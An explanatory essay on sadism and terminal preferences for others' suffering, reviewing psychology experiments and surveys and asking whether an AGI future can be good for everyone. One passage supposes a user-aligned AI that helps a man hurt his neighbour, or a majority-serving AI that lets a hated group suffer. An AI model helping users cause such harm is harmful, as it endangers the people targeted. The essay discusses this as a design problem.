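# Sadism and the meaning of "AGI going well": can the future be good for everyone if some people want others to suffer?

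## What is a terminal preference for suffering?

A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake, not for what it leads to. Most people have terminal preferences for their own happiness and that of their family and friends. Some also have a terminal preference for certain other people to suffer. Philosophers have long discussed such preferences as malice and cruelty, and psychologists study many of them as sadism. The subject has lately come up in writing about AI because many hope that advanced AI will give people what they want.

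Imagine a powerful AI that tries to give everyone alive what they want. Ruth wants good health, a garden and time to paint. Dennis, her former neighbour, wants Ruth to be in pain. The AI would make most conflicts between people easier to resolve. For example, if two families want the same house, it can build a second one just like it. But it can't resolve the conflict between Ruth and Dennis by making more of something, because Dennis wants the very thing Ruth most wants to avoid. The AI must either hurt her or deny him what he asked for, even if it makes him rich and healthy. How hard this problem is depends a good deal on exactly what Dennis wants.

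### Suffering as a means and as an end

People often hurt each other without wanting the suffering for its own sake. A robber twists a shopkeeper's arm to get the till open. A husband frightens his wife to keep her from leaving. A judge has a thief flogged to deter others from stealing. Each of them has an instrumental preference for someone's suffering, because they want it for the money, control or deterrence it brings.

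The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer based his account of vice on this contrast, and *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* (Hassan, 2025) illustrates it with the film *Reservoir Dogs*. After a failed robbery, two of the robbers discuss the people they shot. They did not want to kill anybody, but preferred it to ten years in prison. Their colleague Mr. Blonde killed shop staff for no such reason, which endangered the whole gang, including him. Later he tortures a captured policeman after telling him that he does not care what the man knows. In Schopenhauer's terms, the first two are egoists because they harm others as a means to their own safety. Mr. Blonde has the vice of malice because he wants the policeman's pain for its own sake.

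We can test for the difference by asking whether the person would still want the suffering if it brought nothing else, and whether they would take a painless substitute that gave all the same results. The robber lets go of the arm once the till is open. In the judge's case, suppose the court could stage the flogging so that the crowd saw agony but the thief felt nothing. A judge who cares only about deterrence should be happy with that. If he feels cheated, he also wanted the thief to suffer.

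The test is harder to apply to real people because their motives are often mixed and, as Hassan notes of Schopenhauer's view, people cannot always identify even their own. Psychologists have tried a rough version in the laboratory by testing who will give up time and effort to hurt a harmless stranger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* reports that some volunteers will.

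Hassan argues that Mr. Blonde wants his victim's pain for its own sake, in reply to the objection that he is an egoist for whom pain is only a means to fun. The argument comes from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, who used it against the idea that all kindness is selfish. Someone who takes pleasure in helping a friend must already care how the friend is doing, or the help would give no pleasure. In the same way, someone who delights in another person's agony must already have an interest in that agony, and the delight is a by-product.

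This seems right for many cases, but probably not all. A person could get a thrill from screams, as others do from a roller coaster, without any prior wish about whoever is screaming. He should be happy to accept a drug or a convincing fake that gives the same thrill, so his preference for suffering is instrumental. Dennis would turn the fake down because Ruth would still be fine.

### Buhler's definition

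Jim Buhler's *Understanding Sadism* (2025) defines sadism as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering (given a certain context)". "Intrinsic" here means the same as "terminal". The words in brackets cover people who want suffering only for some victims or only in some circumstances. Their preference is conditional but still terminal, because when the condition is met they want the suffering for its own sake.

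Psychologists usually define sadism by pleasure. Foulkes (2019), in *Sadism*, a review of the psychological research, defines it as the enjoyment of cruel acts, partly because enjoyment is the one element that all the definitions in the literature share. Buhler's definition doesn't require enjoyment. His example is someone who deeply wants another person to suffer because "they deserve it", works to bring the suffering about, and finds it fair when it comes, but doesn't enjoy it. He counts this person as a sadist because he is worried about the direct preference for more suffering, whatever feeling goes with it. That makes sense from the victim's side, since Ruth is no safer if Dennis wants her in pain out of a sense of duty rather than for pleasure, and an AI that acts on people's preferences would get the same request from him either way.

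One drawback of the definition, which Buhler partly concedes, is that it groups people with very different psychologies under one word, when for practical purposes it may be well worth telling them apart. "Sadist" is also a strange name for a grieving father who wants his daughter's killer to suffer. Here, though, the word covers anyone with a terminal preference that some others suffer, whether or not they take pleasure in it, and it isn't meant as a diagnosis.

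Dropping pleasure from the definition also excludes some people. A woman who finds herself enjoying a rival's humiliation, but would have prevented it if she could, gets pleasure from suffering without wanting it, at least on balance. A sadist in Buhler's sense need not have hurt anyone. Schopenhauer thought that everyone has some malice, alongside egoism and compassion, and that weakness, lack of opportunity and fear of reprisal keep most of it from showing. Hassan adds that malice need not include a wish to do the harm oneself, so Dennis may be content for someone or something else to hurt Ruth.

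### Whose suffering, and under what conditions

A few people seem to want suffering regardless of who the victim is or what the victim has done. Buhler points to criminals who kidnapped strangers and kept devising new ways to torture them, with no other motive that anyone could find. The word "sadist" brings this unconditional kind to mind. Nicolas Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton judge it the rarest kind in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

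Retributive preferences are far more common. Here the person wants someone to suffer because that someone, as the person sees it, deserves it. Buhler's everyday example is trying to ruin the life of an ex-partner. People easily mistake such preferences for instrumental ones, because punishment does often deter. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), drew the line sharply: he allowed punishment only to correct the offender or to guide others, and he condemned revenge that looks to no future benefit as "glorying in the hurt of another". A retributive preference is a preference for what is left over when the correcting and guiding are done. (Elsewhere in the same book Hobbes wrote that he could not conceive of anyone taking pleasure in other people's great harms with no further end. Presumably he took the glory to be the end.)

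Other preferences are directed at an out-group, meaning people the sadist sees as belonging to another tribe, faith or nation. Macé and colleagues think that wishes to do large harms to out-groups played a big part in historical genocides and war crimes. These preferences overlap heavily with retributive ones, because people who hate a group usually believe it has done something terrible. Buhler counts the public torture of medieval Europe and the Spanish Inquisition as examples of both.

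The conditions on a preference matter because the preference may end when they fail. If Dennis wants Ruth to suffer because he believes she poisoned his dog, he may stop wanting it once he sees proof that she did not. If he wants it because of her religion, that proof will not change his mind, but he may lose interest if she converts. If he wants whoever is nearest to suffer, no fact about Ruth will change his mind.

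### Motives that look similar

Spite is the concept closest to a terminal preference for suffering. Macé and colleagues define a spiteful agent as one that is, at least under some conditions, "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Their definition includes vengefulness, but frustrating someone's preferences doesn't always make them suffer. Washington State University's *Is it ever good to be spiteful?* describes a man who runs a coffee shop at a loss, right next to his neighbour's identical one, for the satisfaction of putting the neighbour out of business. If he only wants the other shop to close, he gets what he wants even if the neighbour retires happily.

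Sadism and spite can also blend. Buhler describes people who make a show of eating meat to enjoy a vegetarian's distress. He calls this spiteful sadism, because they want the distress and frustrate her preferences to cause it. Someone who secretly put beef stock in her soup and made sure she never found out would be purely spiteful.

Callousness is indifference to suffering rather than a wish for it. Buhler gives the example of a bullfighting spectator, who may feel nothing for the bull and just enjoy watching something impressive, even though bullfighting looks sadistic. Such a spectator would have no reason to object to the same spectacle with a bull that felt no pain.

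The difficulty is greater with dominance. An officer who humiliates recruits to keep them in line wants obedience, and obedient recruits who did not mind the treatment would suit him just as well. But a person often knows he is in control by seeing someone else suffer. Foulkes makes this point about sexual crimes, where signs of real distress in the victim are also signs that the attacker has power over her, so it may be impossible to tell whether he wanted her distress or the power. The painless-substitute question still has an answer in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone, including the attacker, could find it.

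Consensual sadomasochism usually doesn't involve a terminal preference for suffering. One partner inflicts pain that the other has asked for, and most people who do this are interested only if the other person wants it. *A Comparison of BDSM Sadism* (Erickson) concludes that most people who take the sadistic role are not "everyday sadists", the psychologists' term for people who enjoy cruelty in ordinary life, though those with strong psychopathic traits might be. Psychiatrists make a similar distinction. Foulkes explains that their diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, treats a sexual interest in other people's pain as a disorder only if it distresses the person who has it, disrupts their daily life or leads to harm or crime.

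### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "General" distinguishes it from a chess program or a system that reads X-rays, which may beat every human at one task but be useless at others. Definitions differ on how capable an AGI must be and whether physical work counts. For Ruth and Dennis, the important thing is how much an AGI could do on someone's behalf. Hassan remarks, following Schopenhauer, that the emperor Nero had the means to do great harm easily, while other malicious people ran into practical obstacles. An AGI would remove many practical obstacles, for cruel purposes as much as for kind ones, unless its design or the law prevented it.

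Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what some person or group wants or values. It is difficult because developers train an AI, for instance by having people rate its answers, and hope it learns the aims they intended, rather than programming those aims directly. An AI that pursues something else is misaligned, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about misalignment. But calling an AI "aligned" does not specify which person or group it serves.

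The AI might be aligned with its user. In that case, if Dennis is the user and asks for help in hurting Ruth, a perfectly aligned AI helps him. The AI might instead be aligned with its developer, and most developers would want it to refuse Dennis, out of decency or fear of legal consequences. Ruth's safety then depends on the developer's values and interests, which may not protect her if the developer also wants others to suffer or has a grudge against her. Today's systems roughly combine the two by following the user's instructions within limits that the company sets.

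Or the AI might serve humanity as a whole, which several AI companies describe as their purpose. But humanity includes Dennis, so somebody has to decide how much his wish counts against Ruth's. If millions of people share a hatred of her group, adding up everyone's wishes could go badly for her. The AI would protect animals only as far as enough people wanted it to. So whichever of these masters an AI serves, it can do exactly what its makers intended and still be a disaster for someone who had no say.

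It is easy to confuse what Dennis wants, whether getting it would be good for him, and what anyone, or any AI, ought to do about it. The first is a question of psychology. The answer so far is that he wants Ruth to be in pain for its own sake, perhaps only under certain conditions, though what he would want if he knew more and thought more clearly may be different. Philosophers disagree about the second question. Some hold that a person's life goes better whenever they get what they want, and others that it depends on how the life feels or what it contains. Someone can consistently believe that Dennis really does want Ruth to suffer, that his life really would go better if she did, and that nobody should help him. Someone else can agree that nobody should help him but believe that protecting Ruth deprives him of nothing that matters, because cruelty was never good for him.

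## How many people want others to suffer, and how can one tell?

No study has directly measured how many people want others' suffering for its own sake. Psychologists have asked people whether they enjoy hurting others and watched what they do when they get the chance. Economists have let people pay to destroy a stranger's money. But someone could laugh at a cruel joke or destroy a stranger's money for other reasons, and the main difficulty is ruling those out.

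### Questionnaires

Many studies of sadism use a ten-item questionnaire called the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale. O'Meara, Davies and Hammond derived it from a longer scale and described it in *The Psychometric Properties and Utility of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS)* (2011). Its statements include "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" and "I have fantasies which involve hurting people". Other questionnaires measure sadism together with narcissism, Machiavellianism (being calculating and manipulative) and psychopathy (being callous and impulsive). Psychologists call these four traits the Dark Tetrad.

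Buhler objects that some of the statements have little to do with wanting anyone to suffer. The Short Dark Tetrad scale includes "Watching a fist-fight excites me", which many boxing fans could truthfully say. The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale includes "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", which is about control. The problem is worse in the Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies scale. In the version on PsyToolkit, a site for running psychological studies online, people score higher for liking realistic blood spurts in video games, for enjoying the accidents most in car racing, and for disagreeing that there is too much violence in sport. But the same scale includes "I enjoy physically hurting people", which is more clearly about wanting others to suffer.

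Buhler accepts "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people" as a fairly solid sign of sadism, which seems too generous. The statement probably describes a large share of people who have been through a bad divorce, and it doesn't show whether they want the other person to suffer or just to stop.

We can also check whether high scorers enjoy other people's pain. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, a few hundred people read short descriptions of someone coming to harm. For emotional harm, scores on an everyday-sadism questionnaire correlated at .37 with willingness to do something similar, but only at .13 with feeling good about the harm. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) For other kinds of harm, the correlations were .44 and .22. The questionnaire therefore predicted willingness to hurt others better than it predicted enjoyment of their pain, and we would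 expect much the same pattern from a questionnaire that measured callousness.

None of this gives a prevalence figure. The scales rank people from less to more sadistic but have no cutoff for who counts as a sadist. Researchers usually publish averages and correlations, and seldom the share of people who agreed with each statement. Even that share would be hard to interpret if it was small, because some people answer at random or say they like hurting people as a joke, and others who do like it deny it. If one person in a hundred really has the preference and three in a hundred say yes as a joke or without reading the question, most of those who say yes don't have it.

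### Bugs and blasts of noise

It takes more effort to fake behaviour. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, offered 71 psychology students a choice of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or putting up with the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill got a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs in, push down the cover and listen to the crunch. (A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so they all survived.)

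Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill, and another quarter chose to help with the killing. The experimenters deliberately left out any pleasant or neutral job because nearly everyone would have picked it, so these figures don't show that half of all students like killing. The more useful result is that students with higher scores on the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale were more likely to choose killing. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average score, roughly doubled the odds.

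The evidence for this link is weak, though. It was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender and fear of bugs. Without those adjustments, p was .10, meaning that a link at least this strong would turn up about one time in ten if there were none. Even with the adjustments, the data fit anything from a 9 per cent to a tenfold rise in the odds per point on the scale. High scorers who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who did not. But the bug killers had chosen that job, so they may have been in a better mood, or keener on the exercise, before they started.

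In a second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who was supposedly in the next room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with loud white noise. The opponent always set the blast to zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Some students could blast the opponent without doing any extra work. Among them, those with high sadism scores blasted harder (a correlation of .57), as did those with high psychopathy scores (.62). The other students had to earn each blast by counting letters in paragraphs of nonsense text. In this group, sadism scores still correlated with blasting (.40), but the correlation with psychopathy was much weaker (.22).

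This comes close to a test for a terminal preference, because these students put up with boredom to hurt someone who had done nothing to them, and they got nothing else for it. Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person. But the result was only marginal when they controlled for the other dark traits and gender (p = .08), and weaker when they left gender out (p = .14). Their statistics also imply that this calculation used only about 27 people, so a repeat with several hundred would be useful. Even a firm result would leave some doubt about motive, since a student might blast a passive opponent to see whether he ever reacts.

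Boredom seems to make people crueller. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević, Westgate and Schindler, 2021) includes experiments on about 4,000 people. In one, participants had a coffee grinder and some maggots with names within reach, and some of them watched a very dull film. Most participants left the maggots alone, but twelve of the thirteen who put at least one in the grinder had been watching the dull film. In other experiments, bored people were more likely to destroy other participants' pay. When people had nothing else to do, boredom made them crueller whatever their sadism scores, but when they had several other things to do, it made only those with high scores crueller.

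A painless substitute would satisfy someone who harmed a maggot out of boredom but would rather have done a crossword, because that person wanted stimulation. People who still choose cruelty when they have other amusements are more likely to want suffering for its own sake.

### Does the pleasure depend on the victim's pain?

Someone might enjoy blasting an opponent with noise because they like winning, having power over someone, or making a loud noise, none of which requires the opponent to suffer. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people in total. People with higher sadism scores were more aggressive both to those who had provoked them and to those who had not, and they felt more pleasure during the aggression. That pleasure depended on whether they believed the target had suffered.

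This is probably the best laboratory evidence that suffering itself matters to some people, because someone who just liked the noise would not care how it felt to the victim. It still doesn't show that they want the suffering as an end in itself, because Butler's argument has exceptions, and some of these people might want the victim's pain only for the pleasant feeling it gives them.

*Do People Aggress to Improve Their Mood?* (Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips, 2001) tested whether people hurt others to feel better. Participants received insulting criticism, and those led to believe that venting anger is good for you then behaved more aggressively than others. But this extra aggression disappeared among those who had taken a pill that the experimenters falsely said would freeze their mood for a while. People who wanted the critic to suffer for its own sake should have been just as aggressive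 after taking the pill, since it did nothing to protect the critic. So these participants seem to have wanted the pain mainly as a way to feel better. They were ordinary people who had just been insulted, though, and the result might be different for people with high sadism scores.

Sadistic aggression works badly as a way to feel better. Chester and colleagues found that sadism was associated with an increase in negative feelings after the aggression. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester compares the pleasure to that of drinking. The buzz fades quickly, anger and sadness follow, and the sadist may look for another victim as a drinker looks for another round. If that is right, how much people want others to suffer is a poor guide to how good that suffering makes them feel.

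Brain scans can show that revenge is rewarding, but not whether the avenger wants the suffering as a means or an end. In *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, published by the International Society for Research on Aggression, Chester describes an imaging study in which people retaliated against someone who had repeatedly provoked them. Their aggression was associated with activity in the brain's reward circuitry, which he compares to eating chocolate. But the same circuitry responds when people win money, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake.

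### Destroying other people's money

Economists prefer to see what people will give up to make others worse off. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) had participants win money by betting and arbitrarily gave some of them extra. Everyone could then anonymously destroy other people's winnings by paying up to a quarter of the amount destroyed. Nearly two-thirds did so.

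Envy and a sense of fairness explain much of the burning. The richer a participant was, the more of their money the others burned, and some of the rich had done nothing to earn their advantage. Someone who burns an undeserved bonus may just want everyone to end up equal. People may also have burned money because they expected others to burn theirs.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) removed most of these motives in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. Two players received equal amounts of money, and each could destroy some of the other's without gaining anything. When victims could not tell whether their partner or chance had caused a loss, players had no reason to fear retaliation, and they destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2011) had players play only once and charged a small fee for destroying money. Roughly one in ten destroyed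 the other's money when the other would know about it, and roughly one in four did so when a random event could have been to blame. These results fit Schopenhauer's view that fear of reprisal hides much of people's malice.

However, these situations are very artificial. Giving people a button that destroys someone else's money, and little else to do, encourages them to press it. Some will do so out of curiosity, or because they think the experiment is about pressing it. The victim loses only a small sum received minutes earlier, which is annoying but hardly amounts to suffering. The games therefore measure spite more than sadism. They show that many people will do a stranger minor harm for no material gain when nobody can trace it to them, but not that these people would want the stranger to be in pain.

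### Punishing someone who never finds out

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) separated retribution from deterrence in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had broken a fairness norm. In one condition, the offender would never learn of the punishment, so it could not teach or deter him. Both victims and observers often paid anyway.

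Many people therefore want punishment even when it can do no good afterwards. Whether they want suffering is less clear, since an offender who never learns that he has lost money doesn't feel bad about losing it. The punishers may have thought he ought to have less money, without wanting him to suffer. The study also gives a reason to distrust questionnaires, because people who said retribution motivated them were no more likely than others to use the hidden punishment. They may not know their own motives very well.

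In experiments on revenge, however, Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011, *What Gives Victims Satisfaction When They Seek Revenge?*) found that avengers felt satisfied when the offender understood why he was being punished, and that seeing him suffer was not enough. This suggests that at least some vengeful people want to communicate something to the offender. If a sincere apology would satisfy them just as well, their preference for suffering is instrumental.

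### Would people create hell?

A few surveys have asked about far worse punishments. David Althaus, who studies long-term risks from malevolent and fanatical people, asked people in a pilot survey whether we should create hell to punish sinners if it did not exist. He mentioned in an online discussion that 22 per cent of the religious participants at least tentatively agreed.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) reports a much larger survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers kept only the 1,084 who passed attention checks, said they had answered honestly and did not badly contradict themselves. One question was whether, if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". About 18 to 20 per cent agreed in the main British and American samples,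 and 51 to 57 per cent agreed in the other four countries.

The researchers counted these answers only from people who also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and who separately said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. That left 11 to 14 per cent in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two similar questions, including one on whether people would create such a system themselves if they could, gave slightly lower figures.

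Someone who answered completely at random would meet the strict standard only about 4 per cent of the time, because "Forever" was the last of eleven options and three of the seven points on the agreement scale counted as agreeing. Careless participants who agree with everything, or always click at the far end of the scale, would meet it much more often. The data from Pakistan were especially poor, because only 13 per cent of participants there passed the checks. Of those who passed, 51 per cent wanted to create hell, 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and about 11 per cent remained when the question about humanity was added.

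What people meant by their answers is also uncertain. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that some may have read the question as asking whether evil people are bad, and agreed enthusiastically. Others may have thought of hell as a deterrent. People who take paid online surveys are also not representative of their countries. None of the respondents had to build a hell or watch it operate, but with a powerful enough AI, getting what you want might take no more effort than answering a survey question.

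Wanting hell correlated at only .25 with an eight-item sadism scale, which the researchers chose because it has no questions about who deserves to suffer. Some of the questions about fanaticism had slightly stronger correlations. For example, wanting society to uphold one's own core beliefs without exception, whatever other people think, correlated with wanting hell at .37. A survey that measured only pleasure in cruelty would probably miss many of the people who want others to suffer for ever.

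### Cruelty as a means or a duty

All this may overstate how often people are cruel because they enjoy it. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister argued in *Evil* (1997) that most people who do terrible things do them for money or power, because their pride has been hurt, or because they think a great cause requires it. He thought that only a small minority of perpetrators enjoy causing harm, and that victims overestimate how many do because, to them, the harm looks like the goal.

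Fiske and Rai go further in *Virtuous Violence* (2015), arguing that most violence is moral in the eyes of those who commit it. Fathers who beat their sons, gangs that punish informers and families that kill daughters for "dishonouring" them tend to think their relationships require the violence, and many dislike committing it.

If Baumeister is right about ordinary criminals and soldiers, counting cruel acts greatly overstates how many people have a terminal preference for suffering. Fiske and Rai's argument is less reassuring, since someone who hurts people out of duty may still want them to suffer because he thinks they deserve it. *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) found signs of this. Describing strangers in dehumanising language made people more willing to harm them for money, but not more willing to harm them for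 immoral behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that people who harm for money would rather not think about the victim's feelings, while people who harm for moral reasons want a victim who can feel pain and understand why.

### Why would such preferences evolve?

Retributive preferences are the easiest to explain. A person who takes revenge only when he gains from it can be robbed safely whenever revenge would do him more harm than good. Someone who wants revenge for its own sake is a worse target, because thieves can't count on him to hold back. So natural selection could favour a terminal preference for revenge because it deters theft, much as it gave people a taste for sugar without any interest in calories. Consistent with this, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) found that people in laboratory games pay to punish partners they will never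 meet again.

Hostility to out-groups may have evolved because groups competed for mates and other things that only one side could have, an explanation Macé and colleagues cite. Everyday cruelty may have helped people dominate those around them. Victor Nell, in *Cruelty's Rewards* (2006), traces pleasure in cruelty back to hunting, where excitement at a struggling, bleeding animal would have been useful. These accounts are plausible but hard to test, and none explains well why anyone would torture strangers in secret. Buhler suggests that such people have old drives that misfire in a modern setting.

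People may also acquire some of their taste for cruelty over time. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which researchers told people to start by grinding up either one bug or five. Those who started with five had more favourable changes in mood. *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil* (Baumeister and Campbell, 1999) proposes that hurting someone is upsetting at first, that the mind counteracts the distress with a pleasant feeling, and that with repetition the distress fades while the pleasant feeling grows. If so, the number of people who enjoy cruelty depends partly on how many get the chance to practise it.

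### Rough numbers for each kind of preference

Most people seem to want serious wrongdoers to suffer at least a little more than deterrence requires, though few would want the suffering to be extreme or to last.

By strict survey measures, about 10 to 25 per cent of people endorse extreme and permanent punishment, depending on the country. The share who would go through with it is likely to be lower, perhaps much lower, because saying yes in a survey has no consequences and some people misread the questions. But a share close to zero would be surprising.

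In laboratory games, between about 10 and 40 per cent of people will slightly harm a stranger for no material gain, depending mostly on whether anyone can tell who did it. An unknown fraction of them want the stranger to suffer. The noise and bug experiments suggest that some ordinary students want this, but the samples are far too small to say how many.

The share of people who hate an out-group varies too much with time and place for any single number to be useful. In peacetime, few people in a population may want their neighbours to suffer, but after a year of war and propaganda, a great many of the same people may.

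The share of people who want suffering, no matter whose it is, is probably well below a few per cent. Questionnaires can't count a group that small because jokes and careless answers would outnumber the sincere ones. Even one in a thousand would be about eight million people, though that rate is a guess and could easily be too high.

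## Can a world be good for everyone if some people want others to suffer?

If AGI arrives, some of the people alive then will almost certainly be sadists, and "everyone" includes both them and their victims. Whether a world can be good for all of them depends on how strictly we define "good for everyone". The phrase could mean at least four things, and only one of them is logically impossible to achieve if sadists exist.

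### Four standards

The most demanding standard is full satisfaction, where everyone gets what they most want. If Sam wants Victor to suffer and Victor wants not to, no world can be the favourite of both. This holds even if Sam's wish is weak, as long as he would rather Victor suffered when everything else is equal. But full satisfaction is unrealistic even without cruelty, since it is also impossible when two people each want to be the only president of France.

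A more modest standard is that everyone should be better off than they are now, judged by their own preferences. This demands more than a Pareto improvement, which requires only that at least one person be better off and nobody worse off than at a stated baseline. Sam's sadism doesn't make the standard logically impossible to meet, because he may lose his victim but gain so much else that he prefers the new world.

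High welfare depends on how good someone's life is, without comparison to a baseline. A billionaire who loses half her money is worse off than before but still lives well. Likewise, a prisoner's life can improve because his torturers ease off a little and still be terrible. Even if a frustrated wish makes Sam's life go worse, he could still have a good life with one large disappointment in it, as many people do.

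The last standard is fair treatment, where everyone gets what they can fairly claim. Sam can be furious that Victor is safe and still have received everything he was entitled to, just as a man can lose a lawsuit after a fair trial. Sam would make this standard impossible to meet only if he had a fair claim to Victor's suffering and Victor had a fair claim to be spared, and few people would grant both claims.

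Fair treatment allows changes that unanimous consent would block. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) makes a related point about John Stuart Mill's principle of liberty, which permits every Pareto improvement and some other changes too. The paper describes an imaginary community where no change has everyone's support, but the principle allows a move between any two states of society.

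### Victor and Sam

Victor is suffering today, and Sam wants him to. We can score each man's position today as 0, which is only a starting point and doesn't mean they are equally well off. AGI adds 10 to each score. Victor's gain is mostly the end of his suffering, and Sam's is health, money and a longer life. But Sam also loses an amount c when Victor stops suffering, so Victor ends at 10 and Sam at 10 − c.

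If c is 3, Sam ends at 7 and both men gain. If c is 10, Sam ends where he began. If c is 15, he ends at −5 and would rather AGI had never come, though a benefit of 20 would outweigh a loss of 15. But if nothing can compensate Sam for Victor's relief, even a benefit of a million would not be enough.

In all these cases, Sam's best world is Victor's worst. Suppose Sam gets his 10 whatever happens to Victor, and the AI can set Victor's position, V, anywhere from 10 (no suffering) through 0 (as today) to far below 0. If Sam loses in proportion to Victor's relief, he stands at 10 − cV/10. With c = 3, he gets 7 if the AI rescues Victor, 10 if it leaves Victor as he is, and 13 if it pushes Victor down to −10. For any c above 0, Sam's number rises as Victor's falls, so he would pick the world that is worst for Victor if the AI let him choose. The size of c affects only whether he prefers Victor's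 rescue to today's world.

The same formula shows that a rule against making anyone worse off can be bad for Victor, because the more Sam hates him, the more he must suffer for Sam to consent. With c = 15, the AI can remove only two-thirds of Victor's suffering before Sam drops below 0, and with c = 100, only a tenth.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If Victor were fine today, Sam's wish would already be unfulfilled, and keeping Victor safe would take nothing away from Sam. Presumably most sadists are in this position, because most of them have nobody in their power. An AGI that protected everyone would deny these sadists something it could have given them, but would not leave them worse off than they are now.

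Some sadists would also resent their enemies becoming happier, but a deal may still be possible. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes. The heretics want cake and no torture. The fanatic counts each cake he gets as a gain, each cake a heretic gets as an equal loss, and any torture of heretics as a bonus. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, the fanatic comes out 2 ahead (11 − 9), and everyone gains without any torture. The fanatic gets eleven times as much cake as each heretic because he resents other people having any, and the commenter admitted that this isn't especially fair.

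### Could one person block every AI?

The commenter was arguing with Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals a powerful AI should have. Cederborg makes a much stronger claim, that among billions of people there will always be someone for whom no deal is good enough, so no powerful AI can be a Pareto improvement. He was criticizing a proposal that an AI acting for all of humanity should consider only actions that leave nobody worse off than if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) did not exist.

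His example is Bob, who believes that any mind powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that an AI that neglects this duty is unethical. Bob would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, however much it gave him. Dave, whom Bob considers a heretic, strongly objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than with no AI, and if it spares him, Bob is worse off. If the world contains even one pair like them, no AI can leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without it.

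Cederborg argues that Bob's outlook combines ordinary attitudes. Most people think a trained firefighter who comes across a burning house with people inside has a duty to act. Many think badly of someone who sees a serious crime and doesn't bother to call the police. Plenty of people care a great deal about who is in charge, regardless of what they gain from it. And some sincerely believe that heretics deserve hell, which is easy to accept given how many people say in surveys that they would create a hell.

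The commenter thought Bob could be compensated. He pointed out that fanatics already put up with trade that makes heretics richer, and he thought Bob would accept an idle AI in exchange for enough torture of heretics. Cederborg replied that Bob considers an AI unethical if it fails to punish heretics, just as a murderer remains a murderer whatever good he does later, so Bob isn't weighing anything up.

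This explains why Bob would never change his opinion of the AI, but not why he would refuse everything it offered. People often deal with those they consider wicked. If Bob put avoiding an unethical AI above every other good, he ought to spend all his time and money on making one slightly less likely, and hardly anyone lives like that. However, Cederborg doesn't need an infinitely strong preference. There is probably a limit to how much a person can gain from money, health and long life. If the most that any AI could do for Sam is +10, a loss of 11 is enough to rule out the deal. It would be surprising if none of the world's eight billion people were like that.

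The baseline is a weaker point in the argument. The commenter eventually agreed that Cederborg is right if the baseline is a world without superintelligence. Bob would see even an AI that baked one cake and switched itself off as an unethical AI that had been in charge. So the commenter proposed comparing each action with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's existence, and he would have to consider what its makers or somebody else would try next.

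Cederborg answered with a second man, Bob2, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge. For Bob2, any action that spares heretics still makes things worse. The commenter found this less convincing, with good reason. If the helpful AI does nothing, the world may well end up with another AI that wouldn't punish heretics either, and Bob2 would have to prefer that to the helpful AI acting and sparing them.

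The answer may also depend on whether an AI goes by what Bob wants now or by what he would want after learning more. Cederborg was criticising a variant of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would agree on if they knew more and reasoned better. The commenter thought there was a 20 per cent chance that people would give up beliefs like Bob's under these conditions. Cederborg replied that everyone like Bob would have to change their mind, not only Bob. He also thinks that reflection can correct very little in a single strong conviction that has no chain of reasoning behind it.

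At first the commenter also put the chance that no Pareto improvement exists at 20 per cent. Later, after citing figures on how many people say they would accept harm to themselves to make others suffer, he agreed that there was very likely no such improvement.

The argument also works without cruelty. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who disagree about the stones of a ruined temple, which its builders had taken from an even older temple. One thinks a powerful AI must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and the other thinks it must rebuild the newer one. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than live under an AI that chose wrongly. Neither wants anyone to suffer, but together they block every action.

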